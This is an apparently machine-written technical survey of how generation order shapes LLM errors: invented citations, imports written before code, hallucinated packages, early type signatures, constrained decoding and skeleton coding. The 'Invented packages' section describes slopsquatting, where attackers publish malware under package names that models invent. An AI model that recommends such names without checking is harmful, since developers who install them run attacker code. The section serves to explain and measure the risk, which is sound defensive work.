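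Suppose a language model writes a paper whose introduction says "earlier surveys found the same pattern [7]". The number may refer to a particular survey, or the model may have added it because sentences like this usually have one. Either way, the model is very unlikely to skip entry 7 when it writes the reference list, because published lists almost never skip a number. A made-up title, however, can consist entirely of likely words. A human author who found no such survey could delete the sentence, but the model can't delete text it has already generated. If it invents an entry to fit the sentence, the entry will look convincing.

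Models seem to invent references mainly when something calls for them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions on four academic subjects. When the prompt asked for references, the share that Naser couldn't match to a real work ranged from 11% to 57% across models. When it didn't, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. A citation number that the model has already printed may act like such a request, though this experiment didn't test that.

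In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the one at entry 7. They removed sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements. The models saw the sentences on either side and had to cite exactly as many works as the original sentence did, guessing if unsure. A database search matched 87% of the original references to real works, but only 40% to 82% of the models' references.

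Some of the unmatched references were to real works. Liu and colleagues had another model search the web for 100 unmatched titles from GPT-5.1 and 100 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It classed 28% of GPT-5.1's titles and 73% of Claude's as fabricated, and most of the others as real works with garbled titles. At those rates, about 8% of all GPT-5.1's references and 44% of Claude's would be fabricated. Every prompt required a fixed number of works, so the experiment doesn't show how many fabrications that requirement caused.

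### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can also finish the text first and then look for sources. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this with citing during writing. Nearly all the methods it tests use Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The table shows the versions that searched a collection of documents for evidence. Coverage is the share of the expected citations that appear in the response. Correctness combines the share of the model's citations that are right with the share of the expected citations that it found.

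| Task | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions (ALCE) | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| Questions on long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Citing afterwards covered more of the expected sources, but it was clearly less correct on two of the four tasks. The results were different for more advanced methods. On the open questions, one that cited afterwards had about twice the coverage (75% against 37%) and twice the correctness (42% against 21%) of one that cited while writing. On fact checking, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. These methods differ in much more than when they cite, so the versions in the table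 are a better test of the effect of citation timing.

Human checkers found made-up or out-of-collection citations in 41% of responses with citations added during writing and 37% of those with citations added afterwards. Searching for documents mattered more than when the citations were added. On fact checking, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for the model that cited while writing.

Citing afterwards also has a weakness, because the system has to find a source that fits a sentence already written. If no source supports the sentence, the closest match may only be on the same subject. A model that has a source in its context while writing can adjust the sentence to fit the source.

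*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write reports with links in the text. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. That share fell when agents searched more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test may have counted some failures unfairly, because it applied a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that had no link.

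Checking links after writing works well when the only goal is to confirm that they exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimate that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that ten models and agents cited had never existed. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing flagged addresses, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

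### Invented references in published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, but many don't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some references were impossible to match even before language models came into wide use, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, these extra unmatched references made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

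In the *Lancet*, a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University reported far fewer fabricated references in PubMed Central. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* puts the total at 4,046 among 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimated about one in 370 for August 2025. The different periods can't explain such a large gap. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, while Zhao and colleagues inferred their figure from the rise in unmatched titles, so the true rate in journals remains very uncertain.

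Both audits found a steep increase. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Checking by hand changes the numbers considerably. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, ran a program on 2.2 million references from AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The program flagged 2,530 references, but people confirmed only 739 as invalid. Those 739 appeared in 1.07% of the papers. Some are too old to have come from ChatGPT, including a reference in a 2022 paper to a conference talk that isn't in the conference's proceedings. Programs also miss made-up references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*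 (2026) found 13 likely fabrications in 4 of 50 AI survey papers, and an earlier version of the same audit had failed to read any citations from three of those four.

### Errors of memory and errors of order

Most invented references probably come from gaps in a model's memory, because models invent them even without any preceding text. In another part of *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models only for lists of computer science references, and between 14% and 95% were invalid. Asking for 10, 20 or 30 at a time made no consistent difference, but the invalid share rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which the models had seen little of in training.

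In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with references. It invented 1 of 35 references in a general review of major depression and 11 of 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder. If it invented references mainly because it wrote the text before the list, the rates should have been more similar.

Models also get the details of real works wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models that could search the web for the BibTeX entries of 931 papers. Only 51% of the entries were fully correct, although the models didn't have to choose a source or fit it to a sentence. Accuracy on individual details was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones.

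Errors of order are mismatches between the citations and the reference list. The text may cite [7] when the list ends at 6, or entry 7 may be a real paper that belongs to another sentence. Order and memory can also contribute to the same error. A model that can recall a suitable survey can write entry 7 even though the list comes last, but one that can't has to leave a gap or invent a survey, and the number already in the text makes invention more likely.

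A list of real sources in the prompt reduces both problems, since the model can choose a source before it writes the sentence and copy the details afterwards. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, for example, prompts the model to use citations from a supplied file. Correcting the entries in a separate step also helps. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their finished entries against official records, the share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%. The revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the details that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the models looked up the records while still writing the entries.

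## Import statements and dependency lists written before the code that uses them

Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of code that other people have written. An import statement makes a library, or part of one, available in a file. In Python, for example, `import csv` lets a program use functions for reading tables. Imports normally go at the top of the file, before the code that uses them.

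Programmers rarely know every library they will need when they start. They import the ones they expect to use, write some code, find that they also need today's date, and go back up to add a line. Many editors mark a name that hasn't been imported and offer to add the import. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, point out that in ordinary work the editor, the compiler or a reviewer would often catch a missing import at once. Programmers also delete code and leave behind imports that nothing uses.

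A project may also have a dependency list, a separate file that names the packages to install before the program can run. A package is a library in a form that people can publish and install. The list depends on the imports, which depend on the code.

### A short Python file, token by token

Suppose the ecologist asks a model for a script that adds up her bumblebee counts and saves a bar chart with today's date in the file name. The model writes this in one pass:

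```python
import pandas as pd
import numpy as np
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

counts = pd.read_csv("counts.csv")
totals = counts[["narrow", "wide"]].sum()
totals.plot(kind="bar")
today = datetime.date.today()
plt.savefig(f"counts-{today}.png")
```

After the first `import`, the model might give a probability of 0.7 to `pandas`, a library for working with tables, and 0.1 to the simpler `csv`, though either would work. If `pandas` is chosen, the tokens `as pd` are almost certain to follow, because nearly everyone uses that abbreviation. The next line is less certain, but so many published scripts import `numpy`, a library for numerical calculations, right after `pandas` that the model is likely to do the same whether or not this script needs it. The request for a chart makes `matplotlib` likely too. The model then writes a blank line, ending the list before it has written any of the code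 that will use these libraries.

From here on, the list influences the code. With `pd` in the context, `pd.read_csv` is the obvious way to read the file. If the list had begun with `csv`, the model would probably have written a loop over the rows instead. This influence is mostly helpful because it keeps the code consistent with the list. But adding up two columns doesn't require `numpy`, so that import goes unused. The line with today's date does require `datetime`, which the list doesn't include. When the ecologist runs the script, it reads the counts and draws the chart, then stops with an error just before saving it.

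A simple program can find both mistakes by comparing the names that the file imports with the outside names that it uses:

missing imports = names used but not imported = {datetime}

unused imports = names imported but not used = {np}

The model could have avoided the error without returning to the top. Python allows imports in the middle of a file, so `import datetime` could have gone just above the line that needs it. `pandas` also has its own function for today's date. Java requires imports at the top, but code further down can still use a class by its full name, such as `java.time.LocalDate`. An import list therefore constrains later text less than a figure in an abstract does, as long as the model uses one of these alternatives in time.

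### Errors in 100 generated files

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek wrote for tasks from real projects. Two annotators compared the imports with the libraries' documentation and the code below the imports, and found 228 import errors in 84 of the files.

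| Error | Example | Number | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | Looking for `ChatOpenAI` in `langchain.chat_models` when it is in `langchain_openai` | 93 | The library's documentation |
| Missing import | Using the library AutoGen without importing it | 79 | The rest of the file |
| Invented import | Importing `OpenAIGym`, which doesn't exist | 28 | The library's documentation |
| Deprecated import | Using OpenAI's library in a way that newer versions have replaced | 17 | The library's documentation |
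| Unused import | Importing `requests` and never using it | 11 | The rest of the file |

Missing and unused imports, where the list doesn't match the code, account for 90 of the 228 errors (39%). The other 138 are mainly errors of knowledge. A model that has learned an outdated path will write it whether the imports come at the beginning or the end of the file.

In one example, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, wrote a program of about 60 lines for answering questions about a PDF. Three of its seven import statements didn't work with the current version of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The model had chosen suitable components that still existed, but LangChain's developers had moved them. Writing the rest of the code first would not have shown the model their new locations.

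The 90 mismatches are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the errors caused by writing imports first, because a model may also leave out imports after learning from code that lacks them. Nogueira and colleagues mention submissions to LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, as a possible source of these omissions.

The tasks used LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, frameworks whose developers reorganise them often, so these error rates don't apply to programming in general. Models would probably write fewer wrong paths and deprecated imports with more stable libraries. Mismatches could then make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

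Majdoub and colleagues gave five models 300 further tasks with similar frameworks. Missing and unused imports made up 28% to 33% of the errors, depending on the model. Missing imports had been seven times as common as unused ones in the first set of files, but GPT-5 made 29 errors of one kind and 27 of the other. Models therefore don't always err by listing too few imports.

The researchers then tested a system that looks up the documentation before writing the code and checks the result afterwards. Across the five models, it reduced invented imports by 54% but missing ones by only 29%, as one would expect if documentation mainly corrects errors of knowledge. Unused imports also fell, by 58%, but probably because of the checks. With DeepSeek-V3, the whole system reduced total errors from 196 to 114. Without the documentation search, the total was 177, so most of the improvement depended on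 supplying knowledge the model lacked.

### Missing imports in four compiled languages

In languages such as C++ and Java, a compiler translates the whole program before it runs, and reports an error if the program uses something it hasn't imported. Nogueira and colleagues studied 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems. With an ordinary prompt, missing imports made up these shares of the compilation errors:

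| Language | Missing imports |
|---|---|
| C++ | 57% |
| C | 36% |
| Rust | 21% |
| Java | 8% |

C and C++ programs need an explicit import even to print text, whereas Java and Rust make many common functions available automatically. Models writing Java or Rust therefore have fewer libraries to list in advance and fewer to forget. The share of compilation errors caused by missing imports also depends on how many other errors the models make. Rust had slightly more missing imports than C, but they made up a smaller share because Rust's strict rules produced about twice as many compilation errors overall.

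Differences between models were even larger. Of the 571 compilation errors that Gemini 2.0 Flash made in C++, 532 were missing imports. GPT-oss:120b, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, made only one such error. It also writes from left to right, so writing in that order doesn't make missing imports inevitable. GPT-oss may have done better because it can draft a program in hidden reasoning before it answers, but it is also larger than most of the other models and was trained differently.

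### Invented packages

An import can also name a package that doesn't exist. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks for Python code to store a password safely. The model imports `securehashlib`, a plausible name for a package that nobody has published, and then calls an invented function, `securehashlib.secure_hash`, with an invented setting for the number of rounds.

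Writing imports first can make a model's mistake about what exists harder to fix. Once the model has imported something that doesn't exist, it tends to write code that uses it, much as it may invent a reference to fit a citation number. Deleting the import then isn't enough, because the code that uses it also has to change.

Invented package names are a security risk because almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, collect the names it invents and publish harmful packages under them. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

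Krishna and colleagues tested eleven models in three languages and counted the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. These are five of the models:

| Model | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15% | 38% | 43% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 25% | 46% | 43% |

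A few of the prompts deliberately asked for packages that don't exist, and the rate for these was nearly twice as high. Nemotron has the same size and design as the Llama model it came from, so comparing the two shows how much further training can change the rate. The lower average for JavaScript may partly be luck. Its registry, npm, held about 3.4 million packages, compared with 170,000 for Rust, so a made-up name was more likely to match a real package.

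Newer models do better than most of these, but they still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers from five models and checked the package names against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier study, which used the same prompts on models from 2023 and 2024, found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the newer five, was no worse than the others. All five invented more names in Python than in JavaScript.

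All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and about half of these differed from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the names from tutorials that refer to packages informally, or may have extended a naming convention too far. Both explanations concern what a model has learned, so they would apply wherever in the file it wrote the import.

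So far, Churilov has detected few attacks that use the invented names. Within about six months, people had published packages under 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one package contained malware. Some of the other packages may be harmless, because researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which someone had published malware that the registries had since removed.

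Checking whether a package exists catches only some invented names, because an invented name can belong to a real package that isn't the one the code needs. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the main Python registry.

### Imports that don't match a package name

Some correct imports look invented because a library can have one name in code and another in the package registry. For example, `import cv2` requires a package called `opencv-python`. Even when the code is already finished, a model writing the dependency list must have learned both names.

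Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, asked six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The answers imported 87 different libraries, four of which (4.6%) matched neither Python's standard library nor an installable package. Three of them, `cv2`, `dateutil` and `yaml`, were real libraries that are installed under a different name. These three came up 24 times, and only five of those answers told the user what to install. The fourth, `client`, was part of a larger library.

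The models also imported `sklearn`, whose package is called `scikit-learn`. PyPI also has a deprecated package named `sklearn`, so searching for the import name finds the wrong package.

Latendresse and colleagues found no invented libraries. Their sample was small, but the kind of library probably mattered as well. The typical third-party library in their study was popular and almost eight years old, while Majdoub and colleagues chose frameworks that were changing quickly. This difference is easier to explain by what the models had learned about the libraries than by when they wrote the imports.

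Studies can also overcount invented imports by mistaking correct ones for them. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted the import names of real packages as inventions. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate of invention by about a fifth.

### Working out the imports from finished code

Once the code exists, a system can derive the imports from it. *ZS4C* (Kabir, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early example that used language models, completes code that people posted on Stack Overflow without its imports. It gives the code to a model ten times and keeps the import list that comes up most often. It then tries to compile the result and sends any error messages back to the model.

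ZS4C with GPT-4o made 95.1% of 267 Java examples compile, compared with 63% for SnR, an earlier tool that used logical rules and a database of libraries. ZS4C's imports scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missing and incorrect imports lower the score. With the older GPT-3.5, 72% of the programs compiled when ZS4C only inferred the imports, and 87.3% when it also used the compiler's messages.

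Seeing the code didn't prevent the model from making factual errors. In one case, it omitted `format` from the path of a date-formatting tool, and the compiler's message helped it find the right path. The experiment doesn't show how much the order of writing matters, because Kabir and colleagues didn't compare these imports with imports a model wrote before the code.

Later systems rely more on static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. *YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) writes tests for Java programs. After the model has written a test, the system looks for classes that the test uses but doesn't import, finds them in the project and adds the imports. It also checks whether the imported classes exist. When a model wrote tests for a whole class at a time, 94.6% of YATE's tests compiled, compared with 88.6% for a simpler method. Konstantinou and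 colleagues considered such import errors trivial, so they had both methods repair them automatically. The difference must therefore come mainly from YATE's other improvements.

CATGen, another system for testing Java programs, handles imports both before and after the model writes. *Context Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it first analyses the project and assembles the imports that the test is likely to need. The model receives these as part of a fixed opening and writes the tests below it. The system then adds or corrects imports in the finished code, because the tests may use something that the analysis didn't cover. If a name could refer to several libraries, the system chooses one from the project if possible, and otherwise removes or rewrites the reference instead of inventing a package.

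When CATGen used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 95.6% of its tests compiled. Removing the prepared opening lowered that share by 3 percentage points, and removing the later repairs lowered it by 17. The prepared opening may matter more than the 3-point drop suggests, because the repairs can make up for its absence. When Chen and colleagues replaced the repair stage of an older tool, HITS, with CATGen's, the share of HITS's tests that compiled rose from 67.7% to 85.3%. Adding imports is only one of the eight kinds of repair, and they didn't measure its effect separately.

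After the model had finished, CATGen took 77 seconds to complete its work on all 183 methods under test, including adding some extra tests. Three tools that sent errors back to a language model spent between 28 and 49 minutes on repairs.

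## Function signatures and type declarations fixed before implementations

A programmer can fix a missing import by adding one line, but changing a function signature takes more work because the function's body and every call to it depend on the signature.

Suppose the ecologist wants a function that calculates how many per cent more bumblebees a site's wide hedgerows held than its narrow ones. A model writes it in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare types. A type specifies what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. The first line is the signature. It gives the function two numbers as input and a number as output:

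```typescript
function percentMore(narrow: number, wide: number): number {
  if (narrow === 0) {
    return 0;
  }
  return 100 * (wide - narrow) / narrow;
}
```

While writing the body, the model reaches a case that the signature doesn't allow for. If the narrow hedgerows held no bumblebees, the percentage is undefined, but the function still has to return a number. The model makes it return 0, which the compiler accepts, so a site with no bumblebees in its narrow hedgerows and 12 in its wide ones appears to show no difference.

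The return type `number | null`, which means a number or nothing, would have avoided the problem. A person could go back and change the signature, then adjust the code that uses the result. A model writing in one pass has to keep the type it has already written. It could make the function stop with an error or return `NaN`, a value that stands for "not a number" but counts as a number in TypeScript. Either would be better than 0, but code further up that averages the percentages may not handle either one.

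A return type chosen early can also expose a mistake. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that looks for the largest divisor of a number, other than the number itself. The model's loop never runs if the input is 1 or less, so the function would end without returning anything. This is an error because the signature requires a number, and enforcing the type made the model add `return 1` at the end. That is a sensible default, unlike the misleading 0 that the same rule produced for the hedgerows.

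Errors that involve declarations elsewhere in a program also seem harder to repair. Nogueira and colleagues gave models the compiler's error messages for their faulty contest programs and counted an error as fully fixed if the new program passed all its tests. The models fully fixed 12.4% to 15.4% of errors in each of six types, most of which need a single local edit, but only 7.8% of mismatched parameter types, 7.9% of calls to undeclared functions and 5.3% of undeclared variables.

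### Calls to functions defined further down

Sometimes a call comes before the signature. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that counts even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same backwards. Its main function calls `isPalindrome(i)` above the definition of `isPalindrome`. TypeScript allows such forward references.

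The call to the helper function commits the model to a name, one number as input, and a result that can serve as true or false. When the model writes the definition, it can copy the name and the input from its context, much as it copies a LaTeX label. The call causes trouble only if the helper function turns out to need something the call didn't supply.

### Checking a program before it is finished

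A compiler is designed for complete programs. It rejects half a function simply because a bracket is still open, which doesn't reveal whether the code so far contains a mistake. A prefix checker determines whether the text so far can still become a valid program. If L is the set of all valid programs, a text s passes when

there is some text w such that s followed by w is in L

The continuation w can be any text, even text that doesn't do what the user wants. In the hedgerow function, `return "none"` still passes, because `.length` could follow and make the returned value a number. Once the model adds a semicolon, no continuation can make the program valid.

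Calculating the probability of an opening means adding up the probabilities of all the bodies that could follow it, while a prefix checker only has to establish whether a valid one exists. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Compilation* that even this is impossible to do perfectly for languages with sufficiently complex rules. A practical checker for such a language therefore accepts some partial programs that cannot be completed, rejects some that the model could have completed, or does both.

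Mündler and colleagues built a prefix checker for a large part of TypeScript, which tests whether a partial program could still become a valid one. In their method, type-constrained decoding, the software running the model draws a token and checks the text with that token added. If the text fails, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. Without the checker, the model continues with a comma and the next argument, which causes an error. The checker rejects the comma, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and finds `.toString()`, which the model then writes.

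The researchers tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks. The number of programs that failed to compile fell by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. A perfect check of grammar alone, without types, would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only about 3.5% in relative terms. Every task supplied the function's signature, so the models never implemented a signature they had generated themselves.

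### When the checker blocks a valid program

Mündler and colleagues used type-constrained decoding only for programs that had failed to compile without it. They did this to estimate how a checker for all of TypeScript would perform, since theirs covered only part of the language. As a result, their results can't show whether the checker would have spoiled programs that were fine without it.

Biagiola and colleagues applied the same checker to every program, using the same six models. The models passed significantly more tasks without the checker in 22 of 24 combinations of model, task set and sampling setting. In one of them, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the tasks without the checker and 72.3% with it.

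Some of the errors occurred because the checker didn't support forward references. When a model started to write `isPalindrome` in the main function, the checker blocked the name because the function didn't exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. It then wrote a helper function that nothing called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

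The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compilable programs that one model had written without constraints. Biagiola and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted every valid file in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With it, constrained models did better than unconstrained ones, by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Much of the harm in TypeScript therefore probably came from blocking valid code. Forward references are especially hard to support, because whether a call is valid may not be clear until many lines later.

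A checker that never blocked valid code would still have a limitation. It can reject the next token, but it can't change an earlier line. A Rust function from *Generative Compilation* shows why this matters. The function removes a header from a message and checks the header for the word "HIGH":

| Line of code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];` | Makes `tag` refer to the header inside the message, without copying it |
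| `msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);` | Deletes the header from the message |
| `let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");` | Looks for "HIGH" in `tag` |

Rust doesn't allow a program to change a text while another part of the program still needs to read from it. The third line uses the header that the second line deleted, so the program doesn't compile. The natural fix is to make `tag` a copy in the first line.

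After the model writes `let prio = tag`, the program can still become valid, because `tag` might be the start of a longer name, such as a function defined further down. The dot after `tag` rules this out. A perfect type-constrained decoder would block the dot, leaving the model to continue with the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. The faulty first line would remain, and the model would get no explanation.

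### Generative compilation

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues developed a method that lets the model revise earlier lines. It has five steps:

1. While the model writes, a second program takes the text so far.
2. This program turns the text into a complete one. It keeps the finished statements, shortens or drops the unfinished one, inserts placeholders for missing values and closes the open brackets.
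3. The ordinary Rust compiler checks the result.
4. If the compiler finds no error, the model keeps writing and the next check uses the newest version of the text.
5. If there is an error, the system stops the model and restarts it with the unfinished program and the error message in its prompt.

In the example, the system checks the function just after the model writes the dot. It replaces the unfinished line with a simple use of `tag`, adds a placeholder that can stand for a value of any type, and closes the function. The compiler reports that the second line changes the message while `tag` still refers to it. The system translates this error to refer to the model's own text, and the model then changes the first line to make a copy.

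Existing signatures help with these checks. When the model is partway through a function call, the system uses the compiler to look up how many inputs the function takes and fills in the missing ones with placeholders. A call that already has too many inputs can't become valid, so the compiler rejects it immediately.

The researchers designed the method to avoid false alarms because they do more harm than missed errors. A false alarm makes the model discard good code, while a later check can still catch a missed error. For a small language modelled on Rust, the researchers proved that the method never rejects a program the model could still complete, and that it finds every dead end when it checks between two complete statements. For Rust itself, they rely on less formal arguments and tests.

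To avoid false alarms, the system has to hold back some compiler errors until the relevant part of the program, or the whole file, is finished. Before then, a call may refer to a function that the model hasn't defined yet, a value's type may be unclear until a later line uses it, and a set of required functions may be incomplete.

The researchers replayed 961 faulty files and measured how far the model would have written past an error before the system reported it. The median was 3 lines, compared with 89 when the compiler checked only finished files. But in the slowest quarter of cases, the average delay was 99 lines, and about 90% of these errors involved names, imports or functions that might still have appeared later. The system can't identify a missing definition as a mistake until the model has no place left to add it.

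The main experiment used seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex. They translated libraries from C to Rust and wrote small programs using libraries that had recently changed. On average, 65.9% of their code didn't compile when they received no feedback. This fell to 20.7% when the compiler checked finished files and the models could try again, and to 13.1% with generative compilation. Both kinds of feedback allowed the same maximum number of attempts. Generative compilation also had the highest share of programs that passed their tests in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task.

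Stopping early also saved time. Feedback on finished files added an average of 233 seconds per task, and generative compilation added 135. Error reports averaged 5.5 messages instead of 13.8, because the model had written less code on top of a mistake. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, generative compilation more than halved the average total time compared with feedback on finished files, but the share of its programs that didn't compile barely changed. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty opening after a restart.

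The tasks supplied the function signatures, as in the TypeScript experiments. The results show that models can use early feedback to revise lines in a function body, but they don't show whether models would also revise a poor signature they had written themselves.

### Skeletons supplied in advance

Supplying signatures may itself help a lot. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) argue that people should specify a program's structure before a model writes the code. Their skeletons contain data types, modules and function signatures. Some also contain rules for the whole program and contracts, which describe what each function requires and guarantees.

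The researchers compared skeletons with descriptions of what a program should do, such as examples and tests. They had four models write programs from scratch and measured the share of tests the programs passed.

| Benchmark | Task description only | With the best specification of structure |
|---|---|---|
| SCBench | 71.7% | 89.2% |
| SDDBench | 29.0% | 74.2% |

Descriptions of behaviour raised these scores by at most 9.4 percentage points. Skeletons especially helped smaller models. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on SDDBench rose from 21.1% to 79.5%. This was within about 8 points of the best result from the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly a twenty-sixth of the cost.

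Golatkar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why signatures can help. They consider a program with n steps, each of which takes a new input and the previous step's result, both either 0 or 1. Knowing the interfaces between steps lets someone test each step on its four possible inputs, which takes 4n tests. Testing only the final output can take 2ⁿ tests, because a faulty program may give a wrong answer for just one combination of inputs. For 20 steps, that is 80 tests versus 1,048,576. This is a worst case, and most faults in real programs affect more than one input.

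### Order or information

Golatkar and colleagues started each experiment with a finished program, derived the skeleton from it and then hid the program. The models received the skeleton first, but it had been composed last, like the ecologist's abstract, and it contained decisions that had already worked in a complete program. This makes the experiments weaker evidence for committing early than they would be if the skeletons had been written before the code.

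A model that writes its own skeleton first has no such program to work from. The large gains therefore show how much a good skeleton helps, but not how likely a model is to write one before the code. Golatkar and colleagues say that the pass rate reflects both the information in a specification and the model's ability to use it.

In another of their experiments, the models could run a finished version of the program on any input, and adding a skeleton with contracts still raised the average pass rate from 64.0% to 70.9%. This gain could still come from the information in the skeleton, even though the models could in principle find out everything about the program's behaviour by running it. A model can try only a small number of inputs, and a skeleton can point to cases it wouldn't have thought of. The skeleton also contains information about the program's internal structure, which running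 the program doesn't reveal.

The researchers came closest to testing a model's own commitments in an experiment on repeated repairs. In one version, they asked the models to maintain a skeleton alongside the code. After eight rounds, these models had made 32% fewer calls to the finished program, but their error rates were similar to those of models without a skeleton. This suggests that a skeleton helps organise the work even when it doesn't make the result more accurate.

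The form of the information also matters, at least for weaker models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) wrote the same design for a task-management program in five formats, from ordinary prose to TypeScript signatures with rules. Six models built the program three times from each format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received almost the same quality score with every format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, implemented 33% of the required web addresses from the prose version and 100% from the TypeScript version. Canedo notes that signatures are already code, so a model can implement them without translating the design first. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest score with the TypeScript version.

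Canedo also had Sonnet build the program without any design. The average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08 out of 10, but this overstates the effect because two of the four parts of the score measured how well the program followed the design, which Sonnet hadn't seen. These two parts fell the most. The programs still covered all the required addresses.

Adding more commitments can lower performance. Golatkar and colleagues found that correct but overly detailed contracts lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models. Canedo cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which adding design constraints to a fixed specification lowered performance by 30 percentage points on average.

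### Changing the design during the work

If the value of a skeleton depends on how good it is, a system could write one early and improve it later. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Repo0*, describe a system that makes most of these improvements before it writes any code. It divides a project's requirements among components and measures how well the requirements in each component belong together:

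cohesion = linked pairs of requirements ÷ all possible pairs

A component with four requirements has six possible pairs. If only two are linked, its cohesion is one third. The system may split a component if its cohesion is below two thirds and it has enough requirements. It can also merge components whose requirements largely overlap.

Once no more splits or merges are needed, the system fixes the division into components. For each component, it then writes a skeleton, then tests, and then the implementation. If a test reveals a wrong assumption about an interface, the system can revise the component's description but not the boundaries between components.

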